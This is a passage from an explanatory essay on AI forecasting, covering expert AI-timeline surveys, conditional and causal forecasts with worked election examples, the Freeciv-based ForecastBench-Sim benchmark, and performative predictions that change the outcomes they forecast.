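Current forecasts are hard to correct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey in which panelists forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In an earlier round, described in *Introducing LEAP*, experts gave an average 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research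 into days or weeks.

The panel's record is a weak basis for moving these dates earlier. Recalibration needs many settled questions similar to the one being forecast, and the settled questions are mostly about benchmarks. The panel expected benchmark progress to be slower than it was, but it has been about right on the wider economy, and the 2050 milestone depends on how well AI performs whole jobs. It is more defensible to give more probability to early dates without claiming to know a better median. For a government, a one-in-four chance of very capable AI by 2030 could justify preparations that a median of 2050 would not.

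### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another happens. People making strategy need such forecasts to compare their options. For example, a finance minister deciding whether to raise taxes wants to know the chance of a recession if the government raises them and the chance if it doesn't.

Around the end of 2025, FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, who spoke to FRI's staff, the models seemed to misunderstand the concept. The staff expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump once models understood it. In November 2026 they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions and wouldn't guess how it compared with the average smart person. They hoped to have a better measurement within a few months.

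Companies sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch forecasts an outcome with and without the condition in a single run, so that the two answers stay consistent. This is a sensible design because separate runs could differ by several points through chance alone, but it doesn't make either answer accurate.

A perfectly accurate conditional forecast can still mislead a planner. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being weak at the next election, and one party wins 80% of the time if it is weak and 20% of the time if it is healthy. A downturn follows a weak economy 50% of the time and a healthy one 10% of the time, whoever wins, so the party's winning has no effect on the chance of a downturn. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 such elections.

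| Economy and result | Elections | Downturns |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, party wins | 400 | 200 |
| Weak, party loses | 100 | 50 |
| Healthy, party wins | 100 | 10 |
| Healthy, party loses | 400 | 40 |

The party wins 500 elections, and a downturn follows 210 of them, or 42%. It loses the other 500, and a downturn follows 90, or 18%. A forecaster who gives 42% and 18% has answered the conditional question correctly, but a voter would be wrong to conclude that the party more than doubles the risk, because the party wins more often when a downturn is already more likely.

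In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI might forecast that a socialist nominee would be more likely to win than a moderate, because a party would choose a socialist only during an economic crisis that had already discredited the government. The moderate might still have been the stronger candidate in every situation, including that crisis.

### From conditional to causal

The forecaster can avoid the voter's mistake by separating weak economies from healthy ones. In a weak economy the chance of a downturn is 50% whoever wins, and in a healthy one it is 10%. Averaging the two, weighted by how often each kind of economy occurs, gives a 30% chance of a downturn after either a win or a loss.

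FRI's staff described this approach to Alexander as building a causal forecast from many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no background variables have 1,024 possible combinations, each needing its own forecast. That is too many to ask people for, but an AI could produce them at modest cost. At least one company does something similar, although no study has tested how well it works.

The method depends on measuring the right variables well. Suppose the forecaster can't observe the economy directly and relies on an indicator that is right 80% of the time. Grouping elections by that indicator narrows the gap between a win and a loss only from 24 points to about 18, leaving about three-quarters of the false effect.

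Adding variables can also hide a real effect. If the party would cause a downturn by imposing tariffs, a forecaster who compares only futures with the same tariffs will find that the party makes no difference. The background variables should therefore be ones the decision can't change, such as the state of the economy beforehand. A system that adds every variable it can generate will sometimes include ones the decision does change, and the 1,024 branches would not show the mistake.

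Astral Codex Ten suggests simply telling the AI to answer the causal question. Prediction markets can't do this because they can pay out only on observable events. For the same reason, nobody can score the AI's causal forecasts. FutureSearch added a causal option after the blogger sent it a draft of the essay, but its customers have no way to check the answers.

### Replaying a game with one change

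To score a forecast of a change's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without the change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival nations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. A researcher can copy a saved game, change one thing in the copy and play both versions to the end.

Each forecaster gets a report on a game at turn 60, with six maps and about 300 lines of tables. It answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a nation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Computer-controlled players then continue the game, so the answers are available at once. The answers cannot leak from the web because nobody has played that game before.

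Thirty models answered 4,655 yes-or-no questions about 11 games. Among the nine models that the team examined closely, Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The nine averaged 0.205 on questions about turn 90 and 0.287 on questions about turn 210, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The models answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so the errors did not come from misreading the reports.

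Models that did well in the game also tended to do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions (rank correlation 0.43), so the game seems to measure some of the same skill, though far from all of it. A pilot with ten people shows little about human ability, because their combined forecast was no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

For the causal tests, the team either switched a nation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They asked each model for a forecast before and after telling it of the change, then scored both forecasts against what happened in the changed game. All nine models' scores improved once they knew about the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

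A further test with Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to interpret. Its ordinary forecasts scored 0.169. Adding a meaningless condition to the question barely changed the score, to 0.165, so the conditional wording alone was not confusing the model. With the real change to a republic, the score was 0.360, much worse than always saying 50%. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the content of the change. The score may be so poor because Opus misjudged the effects of becoming a republic, or because the changed games were much harder to predict.

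The experiments don't yet test for the mistake in the election example. That would require comparing nations that became republics on their own with nations that the researchers switched, and the team has not released questions about the first group. Each changed game also has only one outcome, which depends partly on luck. Lee and colleagues propose replaying each game many times with different random events to estimate how likely each outcome was.

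Forecasts in the game have already shown one problem that should worry planners. For a nation's future treasury, models gave a low figure that the result should fall below only 10% of the time. For the latest turns, the result fell below it about half the time, because the models extrapolated steady growth and gave too little weight to wars and collapses. Real disasters are too rare for a test on real events to reveal this problem quickly.

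Alexander argues that Freeciv can provide early evidence because the extra difficulty of conditional and causal questions may be similar in the game and in the world. One reason for doubt is that Freeciv's report contains nearly everything that matters, while a forecaster of real elections may not be able to observe a common cause of the condition and the outcome. Another is that the game's players follow fixed rules, but real governments change their plans, sometimes because of the forecast.

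### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. The paper describes mathematically how outcomes depend on the prediction model people use, and what happens when developers keep retraining that model on the results.

Suppose a supplier has a 20% chance of going bankrupt if nobody publishes a forecast. Lenders who see a forecast withdraw credit in proportion to it, which adds half the forecast figure to the risk. If the forecaster publishes 20%, the real chance becomes 30%. After observing many such cases, the forecaster raises the figure to 30%, and the real chance rises to 35%. Repeated corrections settle at 40%, where the forecast matches the real chance.

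At that point the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and its own forecast accounts for half of the supplier's risk. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point and prove that retraining reaches one if outcomes react weakly enough to predictions. In this example, that condition holds if each extra percentage point in the forecast adds less than one percentage point of risk.

An inaccurate forecast can score better than a stable one. The stable forecast of 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the forecaster published 0% instead, lenders would stay, the risk would remain at 20%, and the expected score would improve to 0.20. If lenders reacted more strongly, so that each point of forecast added 0.7 points of risk, the forecaster would get the best score by publishing 100%. The supplier would then fail 90% of the time, and the expected score would be 0.10.

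The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Developers avoid this problem when they train a model on questions that have already been resolved, because the model's answers could not have influenced the outcomes. The problem could arise if they trained a widely used forecaster on the results of its own published forecasts.

A forecast can prompt action that prevents what it predicts. Suppose an epidemic has an 80% chance of overwhelming hospitals, but a ministry will act if the published forecast is above 50%, cutting the chance to 20%. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the real chance becomes 20%. If it publishes 20%, the ministry does nothing and the chance stays at 80%. No published forecast can match the resulting chance. The 80% warning is much more useful than the 20% forecast, but it would look badly miscalibrated on a leaderboard.

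Strategic forecasts are especially likely to affect the outcomes they predict because their readers often decide those outcomes. The blogger who overrode two AI forecasts about a treaty to slow AI development belongs to a movement that funds work on the treaty. If the funders had accepted the low forecasts and given up, the treaty would have become less likely and the forecasts more accurate. A forecast of rapid AI progress in one country could also persuade a rival to spend more and so speed up AI progress.

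This gets worse when many people rely on the same forecaster. Suppose the supplier's true risk is 20%, and each of its ten lenders withdraws if its forecaster puts that risk above 30%. Each forecaster makes that mistake one time in ten, and each withdrawal adds six percentage points to the true risk. If the lenders use ten independent forecasters, two or fewer withdraw about 93% of the time, and the risk stays at or below 32%. If they all use the same forecaster, they all withdraw one time in ten, and the risk rises to 80%.

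The average number of bankruptcies across many suppliers is the same in both cases, but with a single forecaster, one mistake is enough to ruin a sound company. The mistake is also hard to discover, because most of the suppliers it wrongly rated above 30% do fail. The forecaster's developers would see failures more often than it had forecast and might raise its estimates further.

Using several companies' models would help less than it seems if their errors are as closely correlated as tests suggest. Lenders could instead ask how likely the supplier is to go bankrupt if they keep lending, which separates the supplier's own condition from the lenders' reaction to the forecast. This is a causal question, so the forecasts would be hard to score.

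Existing benchmarks can't detect whether forecasts change the outcomes they predict, because few people act on the forecasts these benchmarks collect, and Metaculus hides the bots' forecasts while questions are open. A forecasting company could measure this effect directly by publishing its forecasts on a random selection of questions, withholding them on the rest, and comparing the outcomes of the two groups.
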